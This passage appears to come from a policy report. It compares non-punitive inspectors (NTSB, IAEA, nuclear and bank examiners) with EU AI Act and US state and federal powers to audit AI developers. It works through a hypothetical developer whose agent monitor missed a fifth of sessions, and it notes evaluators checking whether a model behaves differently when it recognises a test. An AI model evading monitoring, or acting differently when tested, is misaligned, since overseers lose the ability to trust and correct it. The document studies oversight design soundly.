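The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates every civil aviation accident in the United States and the most serious ones on railways, roads, waterways and pipelines. It cannot fine anyone, ground an aircraft or change a regulation. Its statute protects its five members from removal in the same words that once protected FTC commissioners. Trump dismissed its vice-chairman, Alvin Brown, in May 2025. The NTSB would be a good test of the opening in *Slaughter* because it mostly investigates and informs, although it also decides appeals by pilots who have lost their licences.

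After a major crash, a team of specialists from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) goes to the site, usually within hours. Investigators can enter premises, take wreckage and recorders, test parts and subpoena records and witnesses. Under the NTSB's party system, the airline, the manufacturer and the unions can supply technical staff to work in groups led by an NTSB investigator. Lawyers and insurers cannot take part. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation, has a right to join.

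The NTSB needs the companies' help because nobody else knows the aircraft as well. But a manufacturer that may soon be sued has an interest in what the investigators conclude. RAND researchers warned about this conflict in a study the board commissioned in the late 1990s. To limit the risk, the NTSB lets the parties help gather facts but excludes them from the analysis. They can submit their own conclusions, which the NTSB publishes. The board members then vote in public on the probable cause, usually one to two years after the accident.

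Boeing tested these rules after a panel blew off one of its 737 Max planes in January 2024. Two months later, the NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, told a Senate committee that Boeing had still not named the employees who worked on such panels. Boeing supplied the names almost immediately after that. In June, after a Boeing executive had discussed the investigation with journalists, the NTSB cut off the company's access to information from the inquiry and barred it from questioning witnesses at the hearing. Companies value being part of an inquiry, so an inspector that can't fine them can still put pressure on them by restricting their role in it.

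The NTSB's main product is its recommendations. The Secretary of Transportation, who oversees the FAA, has 90 days to answer each one addressed to the department and must give reasons for any refusal. Companies and states have no such duty. The NTSB classifies every reply as acceptable or unacceptable and keeps the recommendation open in a public database until the recipient has acted or clearly will not. It has issued more than 15,000 recommendations since 1967 and counts roughly four-fifths of the closed ones as successes. That share somewhat exaggerates its influence, because some recipients would have made the change anyway and the NTSB may avoid proposing changes it expects them to refuse.

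How fast a recipient acts on a recommendation depends heavily on how burdensome the change would be. In January 2025, an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. Investigators found in existing records 15,214 occasions in a little over three years when a helicopter and an airliner had come within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically. The FAA already had access to this data but had not recognised the danger. In March, investigators recommended closing a helicopter route whenever certain runways were in use, and the FAA restricted the route within days.

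By contrast, the NTSB began calling for automatic braking systems on trains after a collision in Connecticut in 1969. Its recommendations were public, but it could not make anyone follow them, and railways resisted for decades because the technology would cost billions of dollars. Congress made it compulsory in 2008, after a crash in California killed 25 people, and the railways finished installing it in 2020. The NTSB says the technology could have prevented more than 150 accidents in the meantime that killed over 300 people.

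### Why people may say more when nobody is blaming them

Accident investigators try to find out what happened without deciding who is liable. International rules make prevention the sole purpose of an air accident investigation, and US law prevents lawyers from using the NTSB's conclusions as evidence in a claim for damages, though courts can admit much of the factual material.

The argument for this separation is that the people who made a mistake often know most about it. An engineer who expects a prosecutor to read the interview will answer narrowly or bring a lawyer, and the investigator may never learn that three colleagues made the same mistake last month. To prevent the next accident, the investigator needs to know why the mistake was easy to make, whereas a court needs to know whether one person was negligent.

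Danish air traffic controllers used to risk punishment if they reported their own errors, and in the last year of that system they filed about 15 reports. In 2001, Denmark introduced confidential reporting and promised not to penalise people for what they reported, except in cases such as gross negligence. Controllers filed about 980 reports in the following year. A campaign to encourage reporting accompanied the change, and many of the new reports may have been trivial. Still, a sixty-fold increase is hard to explain unless fear had kept many controllers from reporting.

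Witnesses have to believe the promise, and in the United States it is only partial. The NTSB cannot grant immunity from prosecution, so a witness who fears criminal charges may still refuse to talk. Separating investigation from punishment also frustrates victims, who may want someone held responsible for the harm. Britain's rule on compelled answers protects only the person who gives them, so the company can still be prosecuted, and the employee has less to fear from telling the truth about it.

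### Nuclear safeguards

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons must declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Its inspectors weigh and sample the material, seal containers, install cameras and wipe surfaces with cloths that can pick up traces of undeclared work. If the results do not match the declaration, the inspectors tell the IAEA's Director General, who reports to the agency's 35-country Board of Governors. The Board can find the country in non-compliance and refer it to the UN Security Council. Only the Council can impose binding sanctions, and any of its five permanent members can veto them.

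The IAEA can also request a special inspection, which may cover places the country has not declared. Inspectors need the government's agreement for access, but the Board can declare the matter urgent and require the government to cooperate. If the government still refuses, the inspectors cannot force their way in.

North Korea declared a single batch of about 90 grams of plutonium, but the IAEA's samples suggested that it had separated plutonium on several occasions. American satellite photographs also showed two sites that looked like hidden waste stores. In February 1993, the IAEA's Director General, Hans Blix, asked for a special inspection of both. North Korea refused, and in March it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In April, the IAEA's Board referred the case to the UN Security Council.

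The inspectors had done their work well, and their report reached the UN Security Council within weeks. The Council only called on North Korea to reconsider, and China, which could have vetoed even that, abstained. The United States then negotiated a separate deal in 1994, under which North Korea froze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and a promise of two reactors. IAEA inspectors monitored the freeze for eight years, but the special inspection never took place. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December 2002, left the treaty the next month and tested a bomb in October 2006. The Council imposed broad sanctions only after the test.

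The IAEA responded to its failures in Iraq and North Korea with the Additional Protocol of 1997. The protocol lets inspectors visit a much wider range of places, often at 24 hours' notice, but only in countries that accept it.

Iran's case moved more slowly. An opposition group revealed two secret nuclear sites in 2002. The Board delayed a formal finding of non-compliance until September 2005 while European governments negotiated, and the Council imposed sanctions in December 2006. Those sanctions helped produce the 2015 deal, in which Iran accepted limits on enrichment and the closest monitoring the IAEA had carried out anywhere. The United States left the deal in 2018, and from 2021 Iran withdrew much of the extra access.

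On 12 June 2025, the IAEA's Board again found Iran in non-compliance, by 19 votes to 3 with 11 abstentions. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined on 22 June. Israel had prepared the attack long before the vote, but Iranian officials accused the IAEA of paving the way for it, and Iran suspended cooperation in July. An inspector's report can therefore be dangerous for the inspected country even if the inspector has no power to punish, and that gives other governments a reason to refuse access. At the end of 2025, the IAEA still could not verify what had happened to about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, which is close to weapons grade.

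The 2015 deal included a way around the veto. If a party to the deal complained of a serious breach, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that resolution, so a veto would bring the sanctions back. Britain, France and Germany used the clause in August 2025, and the sanctions returned in September over the objections of Russia and China. The threatened ban on trading in Chinese shares would likewise have followed unless someone acted to stop it. Neither threat could restore lost information, though, and Iran admitted no more inspectors to the bombed sites that autumn.

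### Inspectors who stay on site

Some inspectors work at the same site for years. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has posted resident inspectors to nuclear plants since the late 1970s, normally at least two per site. Federal bank regulators keep teams of examiners at the largest banks. Neither group can impose sanctions themselves, but their agencies can.

| | Resident nuclear inspectors | Examiners at large banks |
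|---|---|---|
| Access | Same as plant employees', without advance warning | All books and records, officers under oath |
| Rotation | Normally after seven years at most | Usually about every five years for those in charge |
| Findings | Mostly published, graded by risk | Confidential |
| What the agency can do next | More inspections, fines, shutdown order | Formal orders, fines, removal of managers |

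NRC rules forbid a plant's staff to tell colleagues that an inspector has arrived, unless the inspector asks them to. At Upper Big Branch, such warnings gave foremen time to hide violations. The NRC grades each finding green, white, yellow or red, in order of increasing risk, and worse grades bring more inspections and meetings with more senior officials. Plants with worse grades resemble Harrington's watched group, and because most findings are public, local residents and journalists can see when a plant joins them.

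Resident inspectors did not prevent a near miss at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. In March 2002, workers found that leaking boric acid had eaten a hole through the steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a lining about a centimetre thick to hold back the pressure. Plant records from 2000 had described rust-coloured acid on the lid, but the resident inspectors had not pursued it. Late in 2001, NRC staff drafted an order to shut the plant for inspection by the end of the year, but NRC managers let it run until February. The NRC's inspector general later concluded that a wish to limit the owner's financial losses had strongly influenced that decision. The resident inspectors missed a clue, but officials at headquarters failed more seriously, because they suspected a problem and had the power to act.

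Bank examiners have failed in similar ways. About 65 examiners from one regulator worked at JPMorgan Chase when traders in London lost more than $6 billion in 2012, and a Senate inquiry found that the examiners had not followed up on warning signs. After the financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked a finance professor, David Beim, to review its supervision. His 2009 report described examiners who deferred to banks, and one employee told him that colleagues were visibly captured within three weeks of arriving. In 2012, the New York Fed dismissed Carmen Segarra, an examiner at Goldman Sachs, who said that her superiors had pressed her to soften a finding. She had secretly recorded 46 hours of meetings, in which some colleagues sounded very reluctant to confront the bank. The New York Fed denied any link between her finding and her dismissal, and a court threw out her lawsuit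 without deciding whether her account was true.

These accounts come from people who were looking for problems or had lost a job. *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014), by Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, offers better evidence of leniency. Federal and state examiners alternate at many American banks on a preset schedule, so the study could compare their ratings of the same bank. Federal examiners downgraded banks about twice as often. The economists found that state examiners seemed to worry about the local economy, and found little sign that they were hoping for jobs at the banks. Rotating individual examiners would not remove this kind of leniency, because their employer shares it.

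When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, examiners had 31 open findings against it, about three times as many as at similar banks. The Federal Reserve's own review found that supervisors had not moved quickly or forcefully enough to make the bank fix the problems. Depositors and investors could not respond to the warnings either, because findings about banks are confidential. This secrecy helps prevent runs on sound banks, but it means that only the agency can act if a bank does not. An embedded evaluator who reports only to an AI company's board is in an even weaker position, because no agency can act on the report.

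### When a report is enough

In most of the successful cases, the report went to someone who had the power the inspector lacked and little reason not to use it. The FAA could close a helicopter route by itself, without losing much or admitting that it had broken any law. The railways, the Security Council and the managers at the NRC all had something to lose by acting. Better evidence would probably have made little difference in North Korea's case, because the Council already had laboratory results and photographs.

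A duty to reply helps when an official is slow or inattentive. The 90-day rule makes the Secretary of Transportation put a refusal in writing, and a public refusal is embarrassing if the same kind of accident happens again. The duty has much less effect on an official who is willing to be embarrassed, as the unanswered letter about the inspectors general showed.

Reporting also works better if the inspected organisation needs something from the inspector. Boeing wanted to stay in the investigation and to sell aircraft to airlines that read the NTSB's findings. North Korea decided it could manage without the IAEA's approval. A developer that depends on cautious business customers is more like Boeing, at least while those customers can read the report. If it sells mainly to buyers who care only about capability, or if the findings stay confidential, the inspector needs the backing of a regulator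 that can order the company to act.

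## What European Union law gives AI inspectors

The European Commission can demand information from an AI developer, test a model, and act on what it finds by ordering changes and imposing a fine. The AI Office, a department of the Commission, does this work. Its powers over general-purpose models come from Articles 90 to 93 and 101 of the AI Act, and the Commission has set out the procedure in two regulations.

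In this example, the imaginary developer with a yearly turnover of €20 billion, whose monitor missed a fifth of its agent's sessions for forty days, sells the model in Europe. It told the AI Office that the monitor covered everything, and the gap ended on 10 September 2026. The Act requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", broadly the dangers that could cause serious harm across the EU. A long gap in monitoring could well break that duty.

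### How a case begins

The AI Office might learn of the gap from a company that builds products on the model, since such companies can file complaints. It might also hear from its scientific panel, which has 60 independent experts, according to the European Commission. If the panel has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level, it can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" under Article 90 of the Act.

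The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) requires a majority of all the panel's members to send an alert, so 31 experts would have to vote for it. The Commission pays experts for tasks that the AI Office requests, but not for alerts they prepare on their own initiative. If the experts want to see the developer's logs first, a third of the panel must support the request, and the AI Office then decides whether the request is necessary and proportionate.

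The panel can therefore report but not punish. The AI Office has two weeks to act on a complete alert or close it, and it can delay the start of that period by asking for more information. It must give the panel reasons for refusing a request for documents, but the regulation does not require it to give reasons for closing an alert. The US Secretary of Transportation, by contrast, must explain every refusal of an NTSB recommendation.

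### Documents, tests and outside experts

Article 91 lets the Commission request the technical documentation that developers must keep, and anything else it needs to judge whether they comply. The request must state its purpose, the deadline and the possible fine. Lawyers may answer for the developer, but the developer remains responsible for anything false or incomplete. The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer before the request is sent.

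The developer could probably withhold less as legally privileged in Brussels than in London. In competition cases, the EU's courts protect advice from independent lawyers entitled to practise in the EU, but not advice from a company's own legal department. If the courts apply the same rule to AI, an incident review by the developer's in-house lawyers in California would not be protected. The courts also let companies refuse to answer questions that would amount to admitting a breach, but companies must still hand over existing documents.

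The AI Office needs a further justification to test the model. Under *Article 92*, it can evaluate a model to check compliance if the information it has gathered is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risk in the most advanced models. It must first consult a board of representatives from the member states. If the imaginary developer argued that its documents were sufficient, the AI Office could cite systemic risk instead.

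The right to see source code and weights would be of little use if the developer supplied a slow or restricted connection. The European Commission's 2026 regulation on evaluations therefore lets the Commission set minimum speeds and forbids constraints that materially impede the work. A test that needs a million responses from the model would take nearly 12 days at one response per second, but under three hours at a hundred per second. Evaluators can also ask to inspect and change the model's internal state while it is running, for example to check whether it behaves differently when it appears to recognise a test.

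The Commission may hire outside experts for the evaluation. To judge their independence, it considers their contracts with AI companies over at least the previous 12 months, along with other factors such as shared ownership, shared staff and earlier work for the Commission itself. A recent contract does not automatically disqualify an expert. A strict ban might exclude most of the people who know how to test a frontier model, because developers have been their main clients. Without one, however, the Commission must decide how much commercial dependence is too much.

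Experts must stay independent during the appointment, but the regulation sets no waiting period before they can work for the developer they examined. An expert who hopes for a contract with that developer next year has the same reason to be lenient as the auditors in Gujarat had before the reforms. The developer can object to an expert it considers biased, but the Commission may dismiss the expert on that basis only if the objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves the bias.

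### Models and the products built on them

Neither Article 91 nor Article 92 expressly lets inspectors enter the developer's offices or question its engineers. Such powers exist for AI *systems*, the products that companies build on models. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, puts the AI Office in charge of most systems whose maker also developed the underlying model. The imaginary developer's agent would probably be one of these systems. The table compares the two sets of powers.

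| | Models | A developer's own AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Entry to offices | No express power | Business premises in the EU |
| Questions to staff | No express power | Oral explanations during an inspection |
| Order to preserve data | No express power | Yes |
| Highest fine for misleading answers | 3% of turnover or €15 million | 1% of turnover or €7.5 million |
| Daily penalty for refusing to comply | Mentioned, but without a rate | Up to 5% of average daily turnover |
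| Breach of a binding commitment | Commission can reopen the case | Fine or daily penalty |

For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the daily penalty could reach about €2.7 million. If the company blocks an inspection, the AI Office can ask the national police for help. Some countries also require a judge's permission. The judge checks that the inspection is neither arbitrary nor excessive, but cannot question whether it is necessary or demand the AI Office's file.

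These stronger powers may be hard to use in the example. The duty to reduce systemic risk applies to the model, and an agent that writes software may have few duties of its own as a system. The AI Office could inspect the agent only to check those few duties, so it could not simply use the inspection to get around the limits on examining models. The logs and the engineers may also be in California, where EU officials have no power to enter premises.

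The most important gap in practice is that the Commission cannot order a developer to preserve data. A developer that retrains its model every few weeks could overwrite the version that ran without full monitoring before the AI Office requests that version. The Commission could list particular logs in an early information request, but it would first have to know that they exist.

The two sets of rules have caused some confusion about fines. The lower cap of 1% of annual turnover or €7.5 million, given in summaries such as Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded*, comes from Article 99, which covers AI systems. Under the European Commission's text of Article 101, a model developer that refuses access or sends misleading information faces a fine of up to 3% or €15 million. The lower cap gives companies an incentive to mislead inspectors, a mistake Britain's Parliament also made in the Factory Act of 1833.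 A maker of AI systems with €20 billion in annual turnover risks €200 million for misleading inspectors about a breach that could cost it €600 million.

Equal caps for breaking the rules and refusing access work better, because the Commission always knows when a company has refused access, whereas it may never discover the breach. But Article 101 does not make clear whether a developer that did both could face two fines of up to 3% each. If a single cap covers both, a developer that already expects the maximum fine would not be fined any more for obstructing the inspectors.

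### Corrections, commitments and emergency orders

If the logs confirm the gap, the Commission can turn to Article 93, which lets it request that a developer reduce a risk, restrict sales of the model, or withdraw or recall it. The Commission can fine a developer that does not comply with the request. To request steps against a systemic risk, it must already have evaluated the model and found serious and substantiated cause for concern, so the developer's own admission that the monitor was off might not be enough.

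The developer could avoid such an order by offering to fix the monitor and let outsiders check it. If the Commission makes that offer binding, it can declare that it has no further reason to act. This saves both sides time and probably gets the monitor back on sooner than a contested order would. However, Article 93 does not require the Commission to send inspectors back to check, whereas MSHA did send them back after its warning letters to coal mines.

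If the gap remained and the danger were urgent, the Commission could issue interim measures before opening a case. A rule reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* extends the procedural rights in EU product-safety law to model developers, so the company would normally have at least ten working days to comment on an order affecting it. In an emergency, the Commission can act before hearing the company, but it must hear it as soon as possible afterwards and review the order promptly.

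These emergency powers have an uncertain legal basis. The Commission wrote them into its own 2026 regulation, and Articles 90 to 93 and 101 of the Act do not mention them. A developer could argue that the Act only authorised the Commission to arrange the details of evaluations and fining procedures, not to create a new kind of order. The Commission could reply that Article 93 already lets it take a model off the market, so an interim order does the same thing sooner. It is also unclear whether the Commission could fine a developer just for disobeying an interim order, since Article 101 does not list this as an offence. The Commission might have to prove a breach of the Act itself.

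### From preliminary findings to a fine

The developer has at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings. Its reply can be up to 50 pages, or roughly 40,000 words, plus annexes with evidence. The developer can ask for more time before the deadline if it gives reasons. The Commission may ignore anything that arrives late.

The developer can see the Commission's file only at this stage. The developer's employees get every document that the findings mention, with other parties' secrets removed. A small group of outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can normally see the whole file without redactions, except for the authorities' confidential and internal papers. They may not show the developer's engineers the material withheld from employees, even if an engineer could spot a mistake in a log that an outsider would miss. An adviser from this group who joins the developer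 or a competitor within three years of the investigation must tell the Commission. The regulation does not require this of the experts who evaluated the model.

The Commission has five years to impose a fine. In the example, that period would end in September 2031, but an information request, a request for access, an invitation to a structured dialogue or the opening of a case would each restart it. If the Commission sent an information request in March 2028, it would have until March 2033. The total cannot exceed ten years, so the final deadline would be September 2036, plus any time the case spends before the EU's courts. A developer therefore gains little by stalling until the deadline, though the evidence may be much poorer by then.

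### Going to court

The developer would have about two months to challenge the decision in the EU's General Court, and whoever loses there can appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. The judges can change the amount of a fine, but they can only uphold or cancel an order to withdraw the model.

The decision stays in force during the case, because under the EU's founding treaties a legal challenge does not automatically suspend it. Otherwise, any company could block an EU decision by suing. The developer would have to ask the president of the General Court for a stay and show that it has an arguable case and would suffer serious harm that a later victory could not repair. The judge then weighs that harm against the public interest in applying the decision immediately. Lost money rarely counts unless the loss threatens the company's survival, since a company can usually recover the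 money later.

In 2004, Microsoft failed to get a stay of an order to offer a version of Windows without its media player. A company has a stronger argument for a stay if it would have to reveal secrets, because nobody can make a published secret confidential again. In September 2023, Amazon obtained a stay of an EU rule that would have made it publish information about the advertisements on its site. The Court of Justice lifted the stay six months later. It accepted that Amazon might suffer serious and irreparable harm, but ruled that the public interest outweighed that harm. A developer objecting to an evaluation would have a weaker case for a stay than Amazon did, since the Commission's evaluators must keep what they see confidential.

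A company that appeals against a fine can either pay provisionally, as Intel did, or provide a bank guarantee. If it provides a guarantee and loses, it owes interest at 1.5 percentage points above the European Central Bank's main rate. A fast-growing developer can probably earn more than that on its money, so it would still profit slightly from the delay.

### Ireland's additional safeguards

Several American AI companies have their European headquarters in Dublin, but only the Commission can supervise their models. Irish law is still a useful comparison because it divides powers that the Commission holds together. Ireland's parliament, the Oireachtas, passed the *Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Act 2026* (2026) in July. The Act covers AI products under national supervision.

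Irish inspectors can use reasonable force to enter business premises, demand passwords, and acquire AI products under a false identity to test them. If they reasonably suspect a breach, they can serve a notice that requires a company to fix, withdraw or destroy the product. But the company has 14 working days to appeal, and it cannot be required to comply before that period ends.

Fines go through more stages. The inspectors' authority refers the case to an independent adjudicator, who is appointed by a minister and can hold an oral hearing. The company can appeal against the adjudicator's decision, which takes effect only when the High Court confirms it. Such arrangements exist mainly because Ireland's constitution generally reserves the administration of justice for judges.

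An adjudicator who took no part in the investigation is more likely to notice its weaknesses than the officials who ran it, but the process is slower. Ireland's data protection regulator also needs a court to confirm its fines, and most of the billions of euros it has imposed on technology companies remained unpaid in 2025 while those companies appealed. At the 10% return assumed earlier, an interest-free delay of three years would cut the real cost of a €15 million fine to about €11.3 million. The Irish Act's provisions take effect only by ministerial order, so its passage in July did not by itself give inspectors any powers.

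### Secrets and the right to a defence

Developers have reason to worry about the access that EU inspectors can demand. The Commission checks experts' security arrangements, but someone could still steal a model's weights from them. The Commission could reduce this risk by examining the weights on the developer's own machines. Its regulation allows this, because each access decision must specify the technical means of access.

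Turning off the logs is harder to defend. If the weights leaked during an evaluation, the developer might not be able to tell whether the evaluator, an employee or an outside hacker had taken them. But a developer that could watch the tests might adjust the model to pass them. The regulation lets the Commission disable only logs of its own access, and only as far as necessary to protect the evaluation. An encrypted log that neither side could open without a judge's permission would address both concerns, but the regulation does not require one.

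A developer could also complain that the Commission investigates, brings the charge and decides on the fine. In EU competition cases, which are similar, companies have at least four weeks to reply and can ask for an oral hearing. The AI rules give developers 21 days and allow only a written reply. The usual answer to the complaint is that the courts can review the whole case. The European Court of Human Rights accepted this reasoning in 2011, when it allowed an Italian authority to fine the drug company Menarini because Italian judges could fully review the decision.

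That answer is weaker for orders than for fines. If a quarter of the developer's sales are in the EU, an order to withdraw the model there for just over six weeks could cost more in lost sales than the maximum fine of €600 million. But the judges can rewrite only the fine, so a company facing an order would depend much more on the hearing beforehand and on its chances of getting a quick stay.

### Staffing and the first months of enforcement

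The AI Office may have too few people to use all these powers. It had more than 125 staff in 2025, but they also dealt with research, industrial policy and international work. In the Digital Omnibus, the European Parliament and the member states urged the Commission to give it enough permanent staff with technical expertise. But they put this in the preamble and left the budget to a separate procedure, so the AI Office cannot rely on it for money. It can recover its costs from companies that break the rules for AI systems, but it has to pay its inspectors before it finds a breach.

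A shortage of experts would probably affect evaluations more than information requests. A lawyer can draft a request for logs in a few days, but someone then has to read millions of lines to work out which sessions the monitor missed, which the developer's engineers already know. Without comparable staff, the AI Office would depend on the developer to explain its own evidence, or on outside experts who may have worked for the developer's competitors.

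The European Commission's enforcement powers over AI models began on 2 August 2026. The rules for evaluations and fining proceedings took effect eight days later, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). Shortly before, the Commission had announced that it would continue, and perhaps intensify, its technical discussions with developers, which it called its "first tool of choice", and would use formal powers when discussion was not enough. It added that most of the relevant companies had signed a voluntary code of practice on assessing and reducing systemic risks.

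Ayres and Braithwaite advised regulators to begin this way, with persuasion, but their approach depends on companies believing that tougher measures will follow if persuasion fails. The legal texts show only that the Commission is allowed to take those measures. For 32 years, American mine inspectors had the legal power to declare a pattern of violations but never successfully used it.

The Commission's enforcement of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, gives some idea of how quickly it might act. It opened a case against the social network X in December 2023 and imposed its first fine under that law, €120 million, in December 2025. If the Commission opened a case against the imaginary developer in early 2027, over a monitor that failed in the summer of 2026, and took equally long, it would impose the fine in early 2029.

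## What United States laws and bills give AI auditors

Under American laws and bills, a private auditor examines the developer, a public official decides whether to sue, and a court decides whether the developer broke the law and how much it must pay. An auditor who discovered the forty-day gap in the imaginary developer's monitoring could report it but could not order the company to close it. The European Commission, by contrast, can itself examine a developer, decide that it has broken the law and fine it.

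Congress has not yet passed a law of this kind, but three states have. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 all apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations and put their heaviest duties on developers with annual revenues above $500 million. The table draws mainly on *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), a comparison of the three laws by the law firm DLA Piper.

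| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Outside audit | Not required | Not required | Every year |
| Auditor's legal right of access | None | None | All necessary materials, under the developer's security rules |
| Developer must publish | Safety framework, reports on new models | The same | The same, plus a summary of the audit and a redacted report |
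| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Who can sue | State attorney general | State attorney general | State attorney general |
| Highest penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

Cooley, another law firm, gives 2028 as the start of the whole Illinois law, but DLA Piper dates only the audits to that year.

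### What the state laws leave to developers

Under SB 53, California trusts companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and public bodies then check the claims. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains that the law is meant to produce evidence about AI risks to inform later policies. The law provides for fairly little checking. An earlier version of the bill would have required annual audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before passing it.

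Illinois requires an audit, but mainly of whether the developer follows its own safety framework, so a developer can make the audit easier to pass by promising less. If the imaginary developer had promised in its framework to monitor every session, the auditor would have to report the gap, but might find nothing wrong if the developer had promised only "appropriate monitoring".

The developer also decides what to redact before it sends the report to the state. It may remove trade secrets and information whose release could harm its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and it must explain the redactions as far as those concerns allow. DLA Piper found no clause that explicitly entitles any state body to the unredacted report. The developer must keep an unredacted copy for as long as it offers a frontier model and for five years afterwards, so the evidence should still exist if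 the attorney general persuades a court to order its release.

A state that believes a developer has broken the law has to go to court, as California did when it sued OpenAI. The penalties are small for companies of this size. If each state's court treated the forty-day gap as a single first violation, a developer with annual revenue of $20 billion would owe at most $3 million in total, or 80 minutes of revenue. An attorney general might be able to count several violations, such as one for the gap and another for a false statement about it.

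An audit could cost the developer more through other lawsuits. Cooley warns its clients that the findings may become evidence in investigations and litigation, and advises them to review the role of legal privilege in the audit. A favourable report would help a developer argue that it had taken reasonable care, but would not normally settle the question. Developers, who choose their own auditors in Illinois, therefore have reason to prefer reports that are generally reassuring and vague about particular failures.

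### California's rules for auditors

California has also begun to regulate auditors, without requiring any developer to hire one. SB 813 sets up a voluntary system for certifying independent verification organisations (IVOs). The bill's first version, in 2025, would have given developers a defence against some injury lawsuits if they obtained an IVO's approval. This would have made approval far more valuable to developers and given them a much stronger reason to choose a lenient IVO.

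Under AB 1405, as Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced it in 2025, auditors would enrol with a state agency, which would publish their details and take reports of misconduct. The public register would not show whether a particular audit was any good, but dissatisfied employees and customers would have somewhere to complain.

Certificates will matter more once developers have to hire auditors. Illinois will require audits from January 2028, and California is due to certify IVOs by the same month, so some developers may have to choose their first Illinois auditor before any IVO is certified.

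Executive Order N-9-26 aims to speed up California's implementation of its AI laws and addresses verifiers who work on site at developers. A governor can direct state agencies by executive order, but giving a verifier the right to enter a private company's offices would normally require a statute, so a developer can probably refuse to let verifiers in.

Other states may follow. DLA Piper notes that Virginia has told its officials to study whether an IVO system is feasible, and Utah's legislators are considering mandatory audits.

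### How a federal verifier would work

The *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925) is the most detailed American proposal. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it in the US House in July 2026. Developers that have spent at least $1 billion on AI and earned more than $50 million over three years would need a yearly compliance audit much like the one in Illinois. Those that have spent at least $10 billion and earned more than $5 billion would also have to hire an IVO with a federal licence. The IVO would assess whether the developer's safety measures are good enough, so it could criticise a weak framework even if the developer followed it exactly.

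A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would issue the licences. An applicant would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit a plan describing its tests, methods and staff qualifications. The Under Secretary would have to revoke the licence if the plan was misleading, the IVO lost its independence or new technology made its methods obsolete.

The IVO would also lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out not to meet the bill's safety standard, unless it could show that it had reported the weakness and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to carry out. This would give IVOs a strong reason to report weaknesses in writing.

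The standard itself is weak because it accepts a developer's measures if the model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. In the earlier example, a $50 million safeguard would prevent an expected loss of $1 billion. If the model's other expected benefits come to $20 billion, it passes without the safeguard, although the safeguard is worth 20 times its cost. An IVO could therefore apply the test correctly without checking whether the developer had left out a cheap precaution.

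The bill would require a developer to give the IVO "timely access upon request" to unredacted records, staff and systems. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the office of Rep. Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors, describes broader access, "at any time". Under the bill's wording, a developer could argue for weeks about what counts as timely. It could also impose reasonable security rules narrowly tailored to protect its secrets. The IVO would have to describe any important limit on its access in the report it must issue at least every six months.

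### From a report to a correction

Suppose the imaginary developer has assured the Under Secretary in a formal report that its monitor covers everything, and its IVO then discovers the gap. Within seven days of concluding that the assurance is wrong, the IVO must send a supplemental report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time. The developer then has seven days to describe its response, and the IVO has another seven to assess whether that response is adequate. The developer must send the Under Secretary both the response and the IVO's assessment within 21 days of receiving the supplemental report. Under the White House accord, the developer could keep the supplemental report to itself, but here it cannot because the IVO also sends the report to the Under Secretary.

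After that, officials would have limited options. The developer must say what it will do, but no clause clearly requires it to follow the IVO's recommendations or meet the safety standard. The US Attorney General could sue over the false assurance. Because the bill requires developers to comply with their own frameworks, the Attorney General could also ask a court to enforce full monitoring if the developer's framework promised it. If the framework promised less, the outcome would depend on whether the Under Secretary's minimum requirements covered monitoring. An IVO could therefore lose its licence over a model's failure to meet the standard even if the developer paid no penalty for that failure.

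The list of duties that carry a fine also seems to contain a drafting mistake. It includes the clause that lets state attorneys general sign up for the reports, although that clause imposes no duty on developers, and it omits the next clause, which requires developers and IVOs to keep each report and its supporting material for five years. A developer that threw away the evidence behind an unfavourable report would not face a fine under that list, though other laws against destroying evidence might apply.

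### Emergency orders

The bill provides a much stronger remedy if an IVO finds an imminent catastrophic risk. The IVO must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who can suspend or restrict the model, including its use inside the company. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident such as a cyberattack that an AI model carries out without meaningful human oversight. The forty-day gap alone would probably not meet this test.

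| Step | Time limit in the bill |
|---|---|
| IVO refers an imminent catastrophic risk | 72 hours after it determines that one exists |
| Provisional order | Lapses after 45 days at most |
| Developer asks for a hearing | 10 days after receiving the provisional order |
| Secretary decides after the hearing | 30 days after the request |
| Final order | Lapses after 90 days unless the Secretary makes a new finding |
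| Secretary answers a request to lift an order | 14 days |
| Court sets a timetable for a challenge | 10 days after the developer sues |

The 72 hours start when the IVO makes its own determination, so an IVO reluctant to upset its client can delay by continuing to study the question. The Secretary also doesn't have to act on a referral.

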